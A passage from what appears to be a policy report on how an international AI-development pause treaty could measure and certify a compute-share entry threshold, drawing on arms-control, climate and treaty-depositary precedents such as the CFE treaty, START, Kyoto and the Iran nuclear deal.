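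Kyoto's negotiators avoided this problem because their figures came from reports required by an earlier treaty, the 1992 climate convention. Each industrialised country had to submit its first report within six months of the convention taking effect for it. Most of these reports were due in 1994, three years before the Kyoto conference. Governments may have had other reasons to shade their figures, but they could not have done so with Kyoto's entry clause in mind, because it had not yet been written.

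No treaty obliges states to report how many AI chips they have. States could report their figures when they ratify a pause agreement, as they do under the protocol on hazardous cargo. But a threshold set as a share of world compute also requires a figure for every country that stays out, and those countries have the least reason to supply one.

### The Vienna dispute over troop numbers

In 1973, NATO and Warsaw Pact governments began talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in Central Europe. NATO wanted to limit each alliance to about 700,000 ground troops there. Each side would cut its troops above that limit, so a higher count meant a bigger cut.

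The East gave no figures of its own until June 1976. As Brady recounts in *Negotiating European Security* (1981), it then reported 805,000 ground troops, while Western governments put the number more than 150,000 higher.

| Ground troops | Strength | Cut needed to reach 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | about 791,000 | about 91,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, Eastern figures | 805,000 | 105,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, Western estimate | more than 960,000 | more than 260,000 |

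The alliances were already almost equal by the Eastern figures and would make similar cuts, but by the Western estimate the East had to cut almost three times as many soldiers as NATO. In 1978 the East accepted the ceiling on the condition that the West accept Eastern figures. The two sides then agreed on the target but still disagreed about how far the East was from it.

Brady suggests that different counting rules may explain the gap. The West counted everyone who wore an army uniform, while the East counted people whose jobs normally belong to ground forces. A uniformed soldier who built railways would count under the first rule but perhaps not the second. The West asked for figures on each division to find out where the counts differed. The East replied that this was an attempt to learn how its forces were organised, and the West could not promise that the extra detail would settle the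 matter. When both sides updated their figures in 1980, the gap was still about 150,000.

Outside evidence could not settle the numbers either. *MBFR Options* (Hill, 1983), a paper that American officials prepared for the White House, explains that US intelligence could not count soldiers directly and inferred their number from the structure of units. Even inspectors could not have made a full count, because neither alliance would have allowed the other enough access.

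The paper compares three times at which the sides might settle the figures. If the West kept insisting on agreement before signature, the stalemate would probably continue. If the sides signed first and settled the figures before any cuts, inspectors could visit a random sample of Eastern units. That might push the East to accept Western figures, or to shrink its forces to match its claims before the inspectors arrived, but the officials expected the East to refuse. The sides could also withdraw 13,000 American and 30,000 Soviet troops first and settle the figures afterwards, but if they then failed to agree, the United States might find it politically impossible to send its troops back.

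In December 1985 NATO stopped insisting that the two sides agree on troop figures before the first withdrawals. They then could not agree on inspections, and the talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

The data dispute blocked agreement for years, but it was probably not the only obstacle. Brady writes that nobody involved in preparing the talks expected early or significant cuts. The Nixon administration used the talks to resist pressure in Congress to bring troops home, and the East had agreed to them in return for a separate conference on European security. Christoph Bluth, who studied Eastern archives, finds that the East was trying to preserve its advantages while constraining West German forces. A government content with the status quo loses little by prolonging a dispute over figures, and some governments would be in that position in talks on an AI pause.

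### The 1990 treaty and the Soviet naval infantry

By the late 1980s the Soviet government had changed its mind about publishing figures. The *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988) records the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, telling his Warsaw Pact colleagues that their figures had to be exact. He believed the West already knew Eastern strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks, and would expose any lie. The Pact published detailed figures in January 1989. They still differed from NATO's, but an American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* called them "in the right ballpark". New talks opened that March.

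Those talks led to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited equipment such as tanks and artillery between the Atlantic and the Urals. Equipment is easier to count than soldiers. The 22 signatories exchanged figures when they signed on 19 November 1990, and two arguments about the Soviet figures began almost at once.

American officials first suspected that Moscow had left out between 20,000 and 40,000 items. The Soviet Union answered that it had moved large amounts of equipment east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area, before signing. It had reported 41,580 tanks in the area in July 1988 and only 20,694 at signature. By January 1991, American intelligence had cut its estimate of the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000 items. If a compute treaty assigned chips by location, a state could likewise change its weight by moving chips across a border before the reference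 date, and the table would still be accurate.

The other argument was about what the treaty covered. The Soviet Union had transferred three army divisions to the navy as coastal defence and naval infantry units, and maintained that their weapons did not count. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an official American commentary, the Soviet figures at signature omitted over 6,000 items held by these units, the Strategic Rocket Forces and several other organisations. The signatories had 90 days to correct their data. The Soviet Union conceded some items in that time, including the tanks and artillery of its internal security forces, but still left out almost 5,500.

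The disputed weapons amounted to less than a tenth of the nearly 64,000 that Moscow had declared. But all 22 signatories had to ratify the treaty, so any of them could hold it up. In February 1991 the US government confirmed that it would not send the treaty to the Senate until the Soviet Union complied (Los Angeles Times, 1991). In March, Moscow offered to count half of about 5,000 disputed weapons (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Offer U.S. ‘Half a Loaf’ on European Arms Treaty*), but Washington wanted more.

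The two governments settled the dispute in June. At a conference of all the signatories in Vienna on 14 June, the Soviet Union made a legally binding statement, outside the treaty, that it would cut 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces beyond what the treaty required. These numbers matched the holdings of its coastal defence and naval infantry units. The Strategic Rocket Forces could keep up to 1,701 armoured personnel carriers without any matching cut, so the Soviet Union offset about two-thirds of the disputed weapons. For 753 of the cuts, it only had to remove the seats on one side of a troop carrier and weld in ammunition racks, which put the vehicle outside the treaty's limits.

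Neither government had to give up its reading of the treaty. The drafters invented a phrase, "conventional armaments and equipment in the Treaty-limited categories", to refer to the weapons without saying whether the treaty limited them. A British minister told Parliament that the other signatories had accepted the result as a basis for ratification (Hansard, 1991), and the US Senate approved the treaty in November.

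The settlement took almost seven months, even though the signatories had a text, a deadline for corrections and a joint body to discuss the data. They had agreed to apply parts of the treaty provisionally from signature, so the joint body could start work before anyone had ratified it. The dispute also produced a useful rule: from then on, unless the texts specified otherwise, a weapon of a type the treaty limited would count no matter which organisation held it. In a compute treaty, the same rule would cover a data centre that a government transferred to its defence ministry.

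### START's declarations and inspections

In July 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which covered long-range nuclear weapons. Each government declared how many missiles, launchers and bombers it had and where it kept them. Once the treaty was in force, each could send inspectors to the listed sites to check these opening figures, in what were called baseline inspections.

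START did not enter into force until December 1994, largely because the Soviet Union had broken up and left strategic weapons in four new states. Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the US On-Site Inspection Agency said at a briefing that the governments had exchanged preliminary data and later updated them. The inspectors therefore had current figures to check rather than figures from before the treaty was signed.

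This order worked for START because the treaty's entry into force did not depend on the declared figures. A compute treaty with a weight condition would need to finish its checks before the count. Satellites would also help less, because they can photograph a missile silo but cannot show how many chips are inside a building.

### A table that nobody claims is exact

Governments could negotiate the numbers in a compute table. START used figures that everyone knew were artificial. It counted a bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles as one warhead, although the bomber could carry many bombs. Governments could write into the compute table that its figures serve only to decide when the pause begins, and that no government accepts them as a measure of anyone's real capacity.

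Agreeing these numbers may be easier than the Vienna talks suggest. In Vienna, every disputed soldier changed the size of the Eastern cut. An entry weight matters only if it moves some group of parties across the threshold, so governments can disagree about a number and still accept a table if both versions let the same groups start the pause. Suppose the United States holds 70 units of compute, the rest of the world apart from China holds 15, and estimates of China's holding range from 9 to 17. That range is about as wide as the one the smuggling estimates produce.

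| Who joins | Share if China holds 9 | Share if China holds 17 |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 74.5% | 68.6% |
| United States and China | 84.0% | 85.3% |
| United States and the rest | 90.4% | 83.3% |
| China and the rest | 25.5% | 31.4% |

With a threshold of 80%, the two estimates give the same answer in every row, so the negotiators could write down either one. At 70%, the United States could start the pause alone on the lower estimate but not on the higher. At 85%, the United States and China would together reach the threshold only on the higher estimate. The choice of threshold can therefore determine whether a dispute about the data affects the outcome. Choosing a threshold to avoid the dispute works only if the table does not also set how much compute each party may keep running.

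Negotiating the numbers is probably the fastest route, though the 1991 dispute over one country's figures took months. It also requires the least disclosure, because each government has to accept only one number and doesn't have to list any sites. But smaller states may resent the result. Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany complained in 1991 that Washington and Moscow were settling a treaty of 22 states between themselves. The chip registers that parties file later could also embarrass the negotiators. If a state listed at 10% in the table later registered 16%, the pause would legally continue, but other governments might say they had ratified on a false basis.

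### Declarations checked after signature

The parties could instead declare the chips they hold on a fixed date and let inspectors check the declarations between signature and the count. The duties to report and to admit inspectors would have to apply from signature, as parts of the conventional forces treaty did. The text would also need to set a deadline for corrections, after which the table could not be changed.

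Under such a treaty, each chip a party declared would add to its weight but would also come under monitoring. A party that wanted a veto might declare too many chips, which inspectors could catch by asking to see them. A party that planned to cheat on the pause would declare too few, and inspectors would have to find the undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to reveal most sites of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner isn't hiding them. A classifier they cite missed all four data centres below that size in its sample. One per cent of world capacity would fit into 18 sites just under that size. Scher and colleagues would therefore combine mandatory reports with evidence such as supply-chain tracking, electricity use and whistleblower tips.

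Chip counts can also go out of date quickly, which was mostly not a problem with missiles. An inspector who arrives six months after the reference date may find twice as many chips as the party declared, because the owner has bought more since. To check the declaration, the inspector would need delivery records as well as a count. If parties had 120 days to declare, as in MIRI's draft, and inspectors had another 120 days to check, the table would be ready about eight months after signature, which is roughly how long world capacity has recently taken to double.

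Inspection would also expose sensitive information. Inspectors would need addresses, access to the buildings and the owners' purchase records, which could show a competitor how much computing power a company was about to have. Many data centres house several customers, so inspecting one customer could expose the others. Shared military bases posed a similar problem in the 1990s. According to *Declared Site Access*, an account of the conventional forces treaty's baseline inspections, a team inspecting one unit on a shared base could look at the common areas but not at areas that only another unit used. Access to sites was still the most contentious issue that American inspectors faced in Eastern states.

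Governments that challenge a declaration may have secrets to protect too. *The CFE Treaty*, an American briefing on the conventional forces treaty, lists pressure on the United States to share sensitive intelligence as one of the concerns about verification. A government that learned of a hidden data centre from an informant might accept a false total rather than reveal how it knew.

### A reporting agreement before the pause

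Under the climate negotiators' sequence, states would first sign a separate agreement that required them only to count their chips and report the totals. Negotiators would later use those reports to fill in the pause agreement's table. States would have time to find errors and settle the counting rules before the totals determined whether training had to stop. They would, however, be more aware of how their figures might later be used than governments were when they reported their 1990 emissions.

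Reporting early does not guarantee an agreed count. The Warsaw Pact published its figures almost two years before the conventional forces treaty, but they did not settle which units the treaty would cover, so the argument over naval infantry still happened. Yazov had also argued that the figures should be honest because the West would notice a lie. Governments know much less about each other's chips, so a false report would be less likely to be exposed. The high estimate of smuggling into China, for example, is more than five times the low one.

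States could report national totals without giving locations. That would protect military sites but not always companies, because in a country with one large AI company the national total is nearly that company's total. Other governments would also be unable to check the figure, so they might ask for more detail, as the West did in Vienna.

A government would have a strong reason to refuse that request. MIRI's draft permits attacks, as a last resort, on facilities developing superintelligence, so a government that listed its data centres and then stayed out of the pause would have given the parties a list of targets.

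The greatest drawback of reporting first is delay. More than five years passed between the signing of the climate convention in 1992 and the adoption of the Kyoto Protocol. MIRI advises against starting with smaller steps that leave AI development running, because it considers the situation already out of hand and doubts that waiting would make it much clearer. Governments could save time by reporting their chips while they negotiated the pause, but each would then know how its figure affected its weight, which would remove the main advantage of reporting first.

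## A depositary as the body that declares the threshold met

However negotiators agree on a compute table, someone must later add up the ratifications and announce that the parties have reached the threshold. Most treaties give this job to a depositary. Article 76 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets general rules for agreements between states, allows the depositary to be one or more states, an international organisation or the head of one, and requires it to act impartially.

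Under Article 77, the depositary keeps the original text, receives signatures and instruments (the formal documents by which states ratify or otherwise join), checks that each is "in due and proper form" and informs the other states. It also tells them when it has received the number of instruments needed for entry into force. For entry into force, the article refers only to a number of instruments, so a duty to check a share of compute would have to come from the pause treaty's own entry-into-force clause.

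The United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999) describes a depositary's daily work. The Secretary-General, who was depositary for 436 agreements by the end of 1993, leaves this work to the UN's Office of Legal Affairs. Its lawyers check that a head of state, head of government or foreign minister has signed each instrument, read any attached statement, and notify the states concerned. They then compare the deposits with the treaty's entry-into-force clause and, if the parties have met its conditions, work out the date the treaty takes effect.

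Small differences in a treaty's wording change the date it enters into force. If the treaty specifies "the ninetieth day after" a deposit, counting starts on the following day, so Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol on 18 November 2004 brought it into force on 16 February 2005. "Three months after" would have meant 18 February. A two-day difference that did not matter for a climate treaty could determine whether a company finishes a training run before an AI pause takes effect.

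### Adding up a frozen table

If the table is frozen, the depositary can declare the threshold met using only the list of ratifications and the annex. Commodity agreements have often worked this way. To enter into force, the 1980 cocoa agreement needed at least five exporting countries with 80% of the exports listed in one annex, and importing countries with 70% of the imports listed in another.

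Without a table, the Secretary-General has had to ask others for help. Before announcing that the convention creating what is now the International Maritime Organization was in force, he sent his tonnage figures to the chairman of the organisation's preparatory committee, who confirmed them. He announced the Montreal Protocol's entry into force only after receiving confirmation, based on the parties' data, that they had met its consumption condition. In a close case, like the ballast water count of 2015, he would have had to choose between competing figures.

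A treaty can also base its threshold on an existing table of figures. A 1984 protocol on paying for air pollution monitoring in Europe could take effect only once its members' combined share of contributions to the UN budget exceeded 40 percent. States had already agreed those percentages for another purpose, but no comparable scale exists for compute.

Under Article 79, the depositary can propose a correction to the treaty's text and make it if no state objects in time. This procedure would fix a misprinted percentage, but a government that thought its weight was wrong could not use it over another government's objection.

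Even a simple count of ratifications can be wrong if one of them turns out to be invalid. A 1930 protocol on statelessness needed ten instruments to enter into force. When Fiji supplied the tenth in May 1973, the Secretary-General announced that the protocol would take effect. One of the other nine was China's ratification from 1935, and the government in Beijing replied that it did not recognise a ratification by "the defunct Government of China". The Secretary-General then sent a second notice, treating the conditions as never having been met.

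China's reply arrived after the tenth instrument, too late for a withdrawal to stop the protocol from entering into force. It worked because China treated the old ratification as void from the beginning. A government that regretted joining a pause might try something similar, perhaps by claiming that its president had no authority to ratify. That would be difficult under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires a manifest violation of a domestic rule of fundamental importance. China's case also arose from a change of government, which few other states could invoke.

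The depositary does not have final authority over such disputes. If a state disputes how the depositary has done its job, Article 77(2) requires the depositary to bring the question to the signatories and the states that have ratified or, where appropriate, to the competent organ of the international organisation concerned. When the United States joined the World Health Organization with a reservation in 1948, the Secretary-General told the other members that he couldn't decide whether it had become a party. He announced American membership only after the World Health Assembly had unanimously accepted the reservation. For other unexpected legal problems that the parties can't resolve, the Secretary-General can ask the UN General Assembly for guidance, and the General Assembly can seek an opinion from the International Court of Justice. In the dispute over the Basel Ban Amendment, the Secretary-General's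 lawyers also deferred to whatever the parties might agree.

The World Health Assembly could decide because the World Health Organization's constitution was already in force. A pause treaty would have no such body before the threshold was met, unless its signatories set one up provisionally, as states did for the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

### Ratifications with reservations

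A state joining a treaty can make a reservation, which is a statement that excludes or changes the effect of some of the treaty's provisions for that state. Suppose a state with 20% of the compute table ratifies a pause with a reservation exempting its military data centres, which hold half its chips. The depositary would have to decide whether to count the full 20%, 10% or nothing.

In 1950 the UN Secretary-General had to work out whether disputed ratifications counted toward the 20 that the Genocide Convention needed. Several of those he had received came with reservations that other states rejected. He asked the General Assembly what to do, and it sought an opinion from the International Court of Justice. In 1952 the Assembly told him to accept such documents, circulate them and leave each state to draw its own legal conclusions.

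The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, had to decide whether to count instruments that carried reservations. According to the United Nations, he at first waited 90 days for objections before announcing that a treaty had entered into force. He eventually stopped doing this, partly because waiting implied a judgement as much as announcing did, and partly because no state had ever objected. He now counts every instrument he has accepted, even if other states have objected to its reservations. Under this practice, data centres exempted by a reservation would still count towards the threshold, so the parties could reach 55% on paper with only 45% of capacity due to stop.

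In September 1982 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights reached a similar result through different reasoning. The American Convention on Human Rights allowed states to ratify with reservations compatible with its purpose. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights asked whether a state that did so became a party when it deposited its ratification, or only after other states had been given up to a year to respond. The court answered unanimously that the state became a party on the day of deposit. The court was deciding when the convention bound a particular state, but its reasoning also bears on the count, since a ratification that takes effect on deposit can be counted from that day.

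That reasoning would be hard to apply to a pause. The judges distinguished human rights treaties, in which each state makes promises to the people under its jurisdiction, from treaties in which states exchange obligations with each other. A state's promise not to torture protects people even if other states don't make the same promise, whereas a state that stops training AI models does so in return for others stopping. Under the usual rule in Article 20(4), a state that joins such an exchange with a reservation becomes a party only once at least one other state has accepted the reservation.

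An even stricter rule might apply if only a few states negotiated the pause. Under Article 20(2), a reservation needs every party's acceptance if the small number of negotiating states and the treaty's purpose show that each agreed to join only if the whole treaty applied to all. Silence for twelve months normally counts as acceptance, so a reservation exempting one data centre could delay for a year the ratification that would meet the threshold. Under his existing practice, the Secretary-General would count that ratification immediately.

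Drafters can avoid most of this by prohibiting reservations, as the cocoa agreement did. The Secretary-General then refuses any instrument that plainly contains one. But a state can try to avoid refusal by calling its statement a declaration. When the Philippines ratified the Law of the Sea Convention, which forbids reservations, it attached a statement about the passage of foreign ships through its waters. Other governments objected that this was a reservation. The Philippines replied that it was only interpreting the text, and the Secretary-General circulated both views without ruling on them. A pause treaty could close this gap by stating that it covers military data centres and that no declaration can exempt them.

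### The European Union and its members

A regional organisation that joins a treaty alongside its members creates a risk of double counting. When the European Community joined the Kyoto Protocol, it declared that it and its members would each act within their own powers to meet their target, according to United Nations depositary records, so both had a reason to ratify. Kyoto's rule against counting the Community in addition to its members was easy to apply because all 15 members ratified on the same day as the Community.

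The Paris Agreement has the same rule, but when the European Union joined in October 2016, only seven of its 28 members had ratified. The emissions table listed the Union at 12.1%, while those seven accounted for less than 5%. The official tally added only the seven members' share, though either figure would have taken the total past 55%.

A compute table would therefore need a separate figure for each member state, and a rule for when the Union ratifies before all its members do. If the Union's ratification counted the compute of every member state, the total could include data centres in countries whose parliaments had not yet approved the pause.

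### Withdrawing before the pause begins

The *Vienna Convention* does not address whether a state may withdraw its ratification before a treaty enters into force. The Secretary-General allows it, reasoning that the treaty does not yet definitely bind anyone. Greece accepted the shipping organisation's convention in 1950, withdrew in 1952 and accepted it again at the end of 1958, this time with a reservation. Spain used the same method in 1958 to add a reservation to a customs agreement.

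In November 2023, Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose depositary is the UN Secretary-General. The treaty's exit clause requires six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision, but it applies only once the treaty is in force, so Russia didn't have to meet either condition. Russia remains a signatory, and the treaty now needs one more ratification to enter into force than it did before.

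This freedom makes it less risky to ratify a conditional pause early, because a government can change its mind if the others don't follow. But it also means the running total can fall, and a state whose weight is needed to meet the threshold can threaten to withdraw unless others offer it something.

The period between reaching the threshold and the start of the pause is more dangerous. According to the United Nations, a state can still withdraw during this period, but its withdrawal does not stop the treaty from entering into force for the rest. Suppose the threshold is 55% and the pause begins 90 days after the parties reach it. States A, B and C hold 30%, 20% and 10% of the frozen table, and they ratify in that order.

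| When A withdraws | Does the pause take effect? | Share it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Before C ratifies | no | none |
| During the 90 days after C ratifies | yes | 30% |
| After the pause begins, using the exit clause | yes, and it continues | 30% |

In the second case, B and C would have to stop without the party that made stopping worthwhile. Kyoto had the same gap. If Russia had withdrawn in the 90 days after ratifying, the protocol would apparently have entered into force with 44.4% of the weight.

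The treaty could require the parties to still hold 55% on the starting day, but then A could cancel the pause by withdrawing at the last moment, after B and C had begun winding down their training runs. It would be safer to forbid withdrawal from when the parties reach the threshold until the pause starts, keep that waiting period short, and require notice from any party that wants to leave afterwards.

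### When coverage falls after the start

Under Article 55, a treaty does not end merely because the number of parties falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The article refers only to the number of parties, but the outcome should be the same for a condition based on their weight. This is because Article 42 allows a treaty to end only under its own terms or the convention's rules, and none of those rules ends a treaty because its members' share has fallen.

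This makes sense for a treaty whose members still benefit from it after others leave. An agreement between countries to recognise one another's driving licences, for example, can continue with fewer members. A pause is different because A's departure may remove B's and C's reason for pausing without changing their obligations.

B and C would have several ways out of the treaty, but most are slow or uncertain. All the remaining parties could agree to end or suspend it, so C would need B's consent to resume training this way. If the treaty had an exit clause, C could use it, though in Miotti's draft that takes six months. Without one, C would have to show that the parties had intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implied it, and then give at least twelve months' notice.

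Article 60 lets a party suspend a treaty in response to a serious breach that radically changes every party's position. Secret training by A might qualify, but lawful withdrawal would not, because it is not a breach. Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee it and it radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. An exit clause shows that the parties foresaw that some might leave. C's obligation would also be unchanged, though riskier to keep.

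So if A left, B and C would each have to judge whether enough others were still taking part, which the entry clause made unnecessary at the start. Article 55 is only a default, so drafters could add a floor below which the obligations are suspended automatically. With a frozen table, the depositary could subtract a departing state's weight as easily as it had added it.

The height of the floor determines which parties can end the pause by leaving, since a party can do so only if its weight exceeds the margin between the participants' combined share and the floor. With A, B and C together at 60% and a floor of 45%, either A or B could end it. With a floor of 35%, only A could, but the pause could then continue with just over a third of capacity. With the floor at the entry threshold of 55%, any of the three could end it.

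A floor based on fixed weights would still not reflect a fall in coverage caused by growth outside the agreement. No state deposits a document when that happens, and the Secretary-General does not monitor treaties for such changes. He takes no action even when a treaty reaches its expiry date. Somebody else would have to measure current capacity and tell the parties.

### Who could hold the office

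The UN Secretary-General has the most experience as a depositary, and Miotti's draft names him to the role. His office normally accepts treaties of worldwide interest that are open to all states, usually ones adopted by the General Assembly or a UN conference. It generally declines agreements among a few countries, because the depositary's work for such agreements is closely tied to carrying them out. He can make exceptions, and once accepted an agreement on small whales and dolphins in the Baltic and North Seas.

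A pause led by the United States and China might not qualify for deposit with the UN Secretary-General. He can also refuse a treaty that conflicts with UN policy or obligations, as he did with an agreement on textiles that seemed at odds with the world trade rules of the time. The military action that MIRI's draft allows might give him a reason to refuse that text, since the UN Charter restricts the use of force. If he accepted, he would not campaign for the pause. When members of a treaty against using the environment as a weapon asked him to encourage others to join, he decided that a depositary should not make such an appeal.

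A single state could serve as depositary instead. The United States holds the original UN Charter, and the Netherlands is depositary for the 1990 treaty on conventional forces. A depositary state that is also a party may have a stake in the result. It could delay the pause by questioning the form of a decisive ratification, or help trigger it by overlooking a disguised reservation. The duty of impartiality forbids both, and a frozen table helps other governments catch a false total. A state with few AI chips would raise less suspicion than the United States or China.

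Joint depositaries could reassure two rivals that neither controls the count. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, named Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States as depositaries, and it could enter into force only after those three and 40 other states had ratified it. A pause agreement could likewise make the United States and China both depositaries and required parties.

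Having several depositaries also lets a government deliver its ratification to a capital that recognises it. Taiwan, for example, deposited its ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Washington in 1970, when the United States still recognised the government in Taipei as China's. This could matter for a pause because Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips. But as a depositary, Beijing would almost certainly refuse to count a ratification from Taipei, and the two depositaries might then announce different totals. The Secretary-General considered sharing the role of depositary for a customs convention on containers but decided against it because the depositaries' practices might differ. A joint arrangement would need a rule for such disagreements before the first ratification arrived.

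The states that have ratified could also make the final declaration. The constitution of the UN Industrial Development Organization took effect only after at least 80 ratifying states had consulted one another and notified the Secretary-General that they agreed to bring it into force. A step like this would let governments check current compute figures before the pause began, but each could then wait to see what the others did. Under the 1981 tin agreement, if the required percentages had not been reached by a set date, the governments that had joined would meet to decide whether to bring it into force among themselves.

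Company pledges would need a different arrangement, since the law of treaties covers only agreements between states and international organisations. Companies could sign a contract appointing a private trustee, perhaps an accounting or law firm, to hold their pledges and announce when the signatories held enough compute. The contract would have to spell out everything that treaty law and UN practice supply by default, including what happens when a company attaches conditions to its pledge or withdraws it.

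A trustee could also keep each pledge secret until the companies reached the threshold, which a treaty depositary normally can't do. No company would then have to tell its investors that it had offered to stop while its rivals carried on. But the companies couldn't check the running total, and one that withdrew quietly could leave the others thinking they were closer to the threshold than they were. Competition authorities might also treat a joint promise to stop training as an agreement between rivals to restrict output, so the companies would probably want legal clearance before signing.

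## Expert bodies and compute registries as certifiers

A depositary can work from documents alone only when the weights are fixed and a party has to do no more than ratify. If the weights float, someone has to measure how much compute the parties and everyone else hold on the day of the count. If the pause depends on conduct, someone has to inspect the data centres. Depositaries don't employ inspectors, so either kind of treaty would need a separate body to establish the facts, even if the depositary still announced the result.

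The IMO could get current weights by buying fleet figures from a data company, because states already kept registers of ships. The closest precedent for certifying conduct is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a five-page report from an inspection agency was enough to end UN sanctions.

### Implementation Day

Iran reached its nuclear deal in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran would cut back its nuclear programme, and the other parties would lift the sanctions imposed because of it. So that neither side had to trust the other's promise, they tied their steps to a single date, Implementation Day, which would arrive once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had verified that Iran had done its part.

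*Annex V*, the deal's implementation plan, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists eleven items for the IAEA to verify. Most refer to numbered paragraphs in a technical annex. "Enrichment Capacity", for example, covers five of them. A twelfth item, further work at the Fordow enrichment plant, was not due until a year after Implementation Day, so it could not delay the others. The plan dealt with Iran's past nuclear work at an earlier stage, so the inspectors could complete the list without settling that dispute.

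The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), dated 16 January, makes forty findings under the eleven headings. A few of them show the range. (Centrifuges are the machines that enrich uranium, raising the proportion of the isotope that reactors and bombs use.)

| Subject | What the IAEA confirmed | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Arak reactor | Iran had removed the reactor's core vessel and filled its openings with concrete | A visible physical change |
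| Natanz plant | At most 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type, in at most 30 groups | A count |
| Uranium stock | At most 300 kg of uranium gas enriched up to 3.67%, or its equivalent | A measured quantity |
| Enrichment level | No enrichment above 3.67% at any declared site | Continuing conduct |
| Inspection rights | Iran had given notice that it would apply a stricter inspection agreement | A document |

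Many of the limits were maximums, which made close calls less likely because Iran could allow for measurement error by keeping its stock well under 300 kg. A party to a pause could easily leave a similar margin by switching off a few more chips than a limit required. It can't do the same with its share of world compute, because that share also depends on what everyone else builds.

The finding on enrichment covered only declared sites. The IAEA did not claim that Iran had no secret ones, and the deal did not require that assurance before the first sanctions ended. The next stage, Transition Day, would come eight years after the deal took effect in October 2015, or sooner if the IAEA made the much broader finding that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful use. The negotiators therefore did not make this stage depend entirely on a finding that the IAEA might never make, and the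 IAEA had not made it when the eight years ended.

The inspectors could answer the narrower questions because they were already in the buildings. They had been monitoring an interim agreement since January 2014, and the IAEA (2016) confirmed that Iran had not enriched uranium above 5% at its declared facilities in that time. By Implementation Day, Iran had also accepted electronic seals and devices that measured enrichment automatically, arranged long-term visas for inspectors, and allowed daily access to Natanz on request. In *IAEA Director General’s Statement on Iran*, the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, said he issued the report after inspectors had verified every required measure. He said in a later IAEA speech that his staff had done this complex and difficult work under intense time pressure.

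Governments had settled the consequences of verification before the inspectors finished. In *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, adopted six days after the deal, the UN Security Council asked the IAEA to report as soon as it had verified the eleven items. When the Council received that report, the provisions of seven earlier resolutions would end automatically, without another vote that a permanent member could threaten to veto.

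The EU had to adopt a regulation in advance lifting its economic and financial sanctions on Implementation Day, and the United States had to issue waivers that took effect the same day. The president already had the power to do so, and the plan left any request for new legislation to Transition Day. Implementation Day came on 16 January, the date of the report.

The report was usable because the inspectors had a closed list of places to check, access to those places, and no say in what followed. These conditions would be harder to reproduce in an AI pause because the IAEA was checking one country that wanted a positive finding, while a pause would involve many parties, some of which might prefer longer inspections. The resolution also states that the deal sets no legal precedent for other states, though negotiators can still borrow the deal's design.

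### A checklist for a pause

A pause treaty could list a few steps that each party must complete before its weight counts. A party might have to file a register of its chips, let inspectors count them at every declared site, install monitoring equipment, and pass a law banning large training runs from the day the pause begins. No party would have to stop training until then, which would avoid the main problem with a conduct threshold, that someone has to stop first. Inspectors would report which parties had completed the steps, and the depositary would add up their frozen weights.

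Suppose four parties ratify a treaty with a 55% threshold, and their frozen weights are 40% for A, 25% for B, 20% for C and 15% for D. If only A and C complete the list, they have 60% and the pause begins. One slow party could not delay the pause, because any three parties hold at least 60%, but A and any other party could delay it if both were slow.

In this design, the inspectors never have to calculate a share. They could still pass a party that had hidden a data centre, because their findings would cover only the sites they knew about, as in Iran.

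A rule that gave a party its full weight or none would also penalize minor delays heavily. If A had finished 39 of its 40 sites, it would still add nothing to the count. Inspectors could give partial credit for each site, but would then have to measure the capacity at each one, which the checklist was meant to avoid. Giving less important items a later deadline, as the Iran deal did at Fordow, would be simpler.

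The domestic laws would need to take effect when the certifier issues its report, without another vote. Otherwise a parliament could reconsider the pause after the other parties had begun preparing to stop. Governments that cannot pass such a law in advance should probably not count towards the threshold until they can.

### Designation under the EU AI Act

The European Union already has a legal procedure that combines a compute figure with expert advice. The AI Act places extra duties, such as testing and incident reporting, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the capabilities that put it in this category. The provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission and can argue in the notification that the model is an exception. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

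The Commission can also designate a model below the compute figure, using criteria such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, but the alert alone does not designate the model. Under Article 52, a provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since designation, and it can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts.

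Compute settles the routine cases here, and the experts can flag the ones it misses. The Commission can also change the compute figure without a vote of the full parliament, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. This power helps a regulator keep up with better algorithms, but it would be dangerous in a participation threshold, because whoever could change the figure could start or prevent the pause.

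States have no body above them comparable to the Commission. If a council of parties made the decision, the governments being assessed would be among the judges. In MIRI's annotated draft, the 15-member Executive Council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected by region. Most decisions need only a majority, so neither the United States nor China could veto a finding alone. The draft does not give the Council the job of certifying a participation threshold, but a drafter could add it.

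### Safety institutes and expert councils

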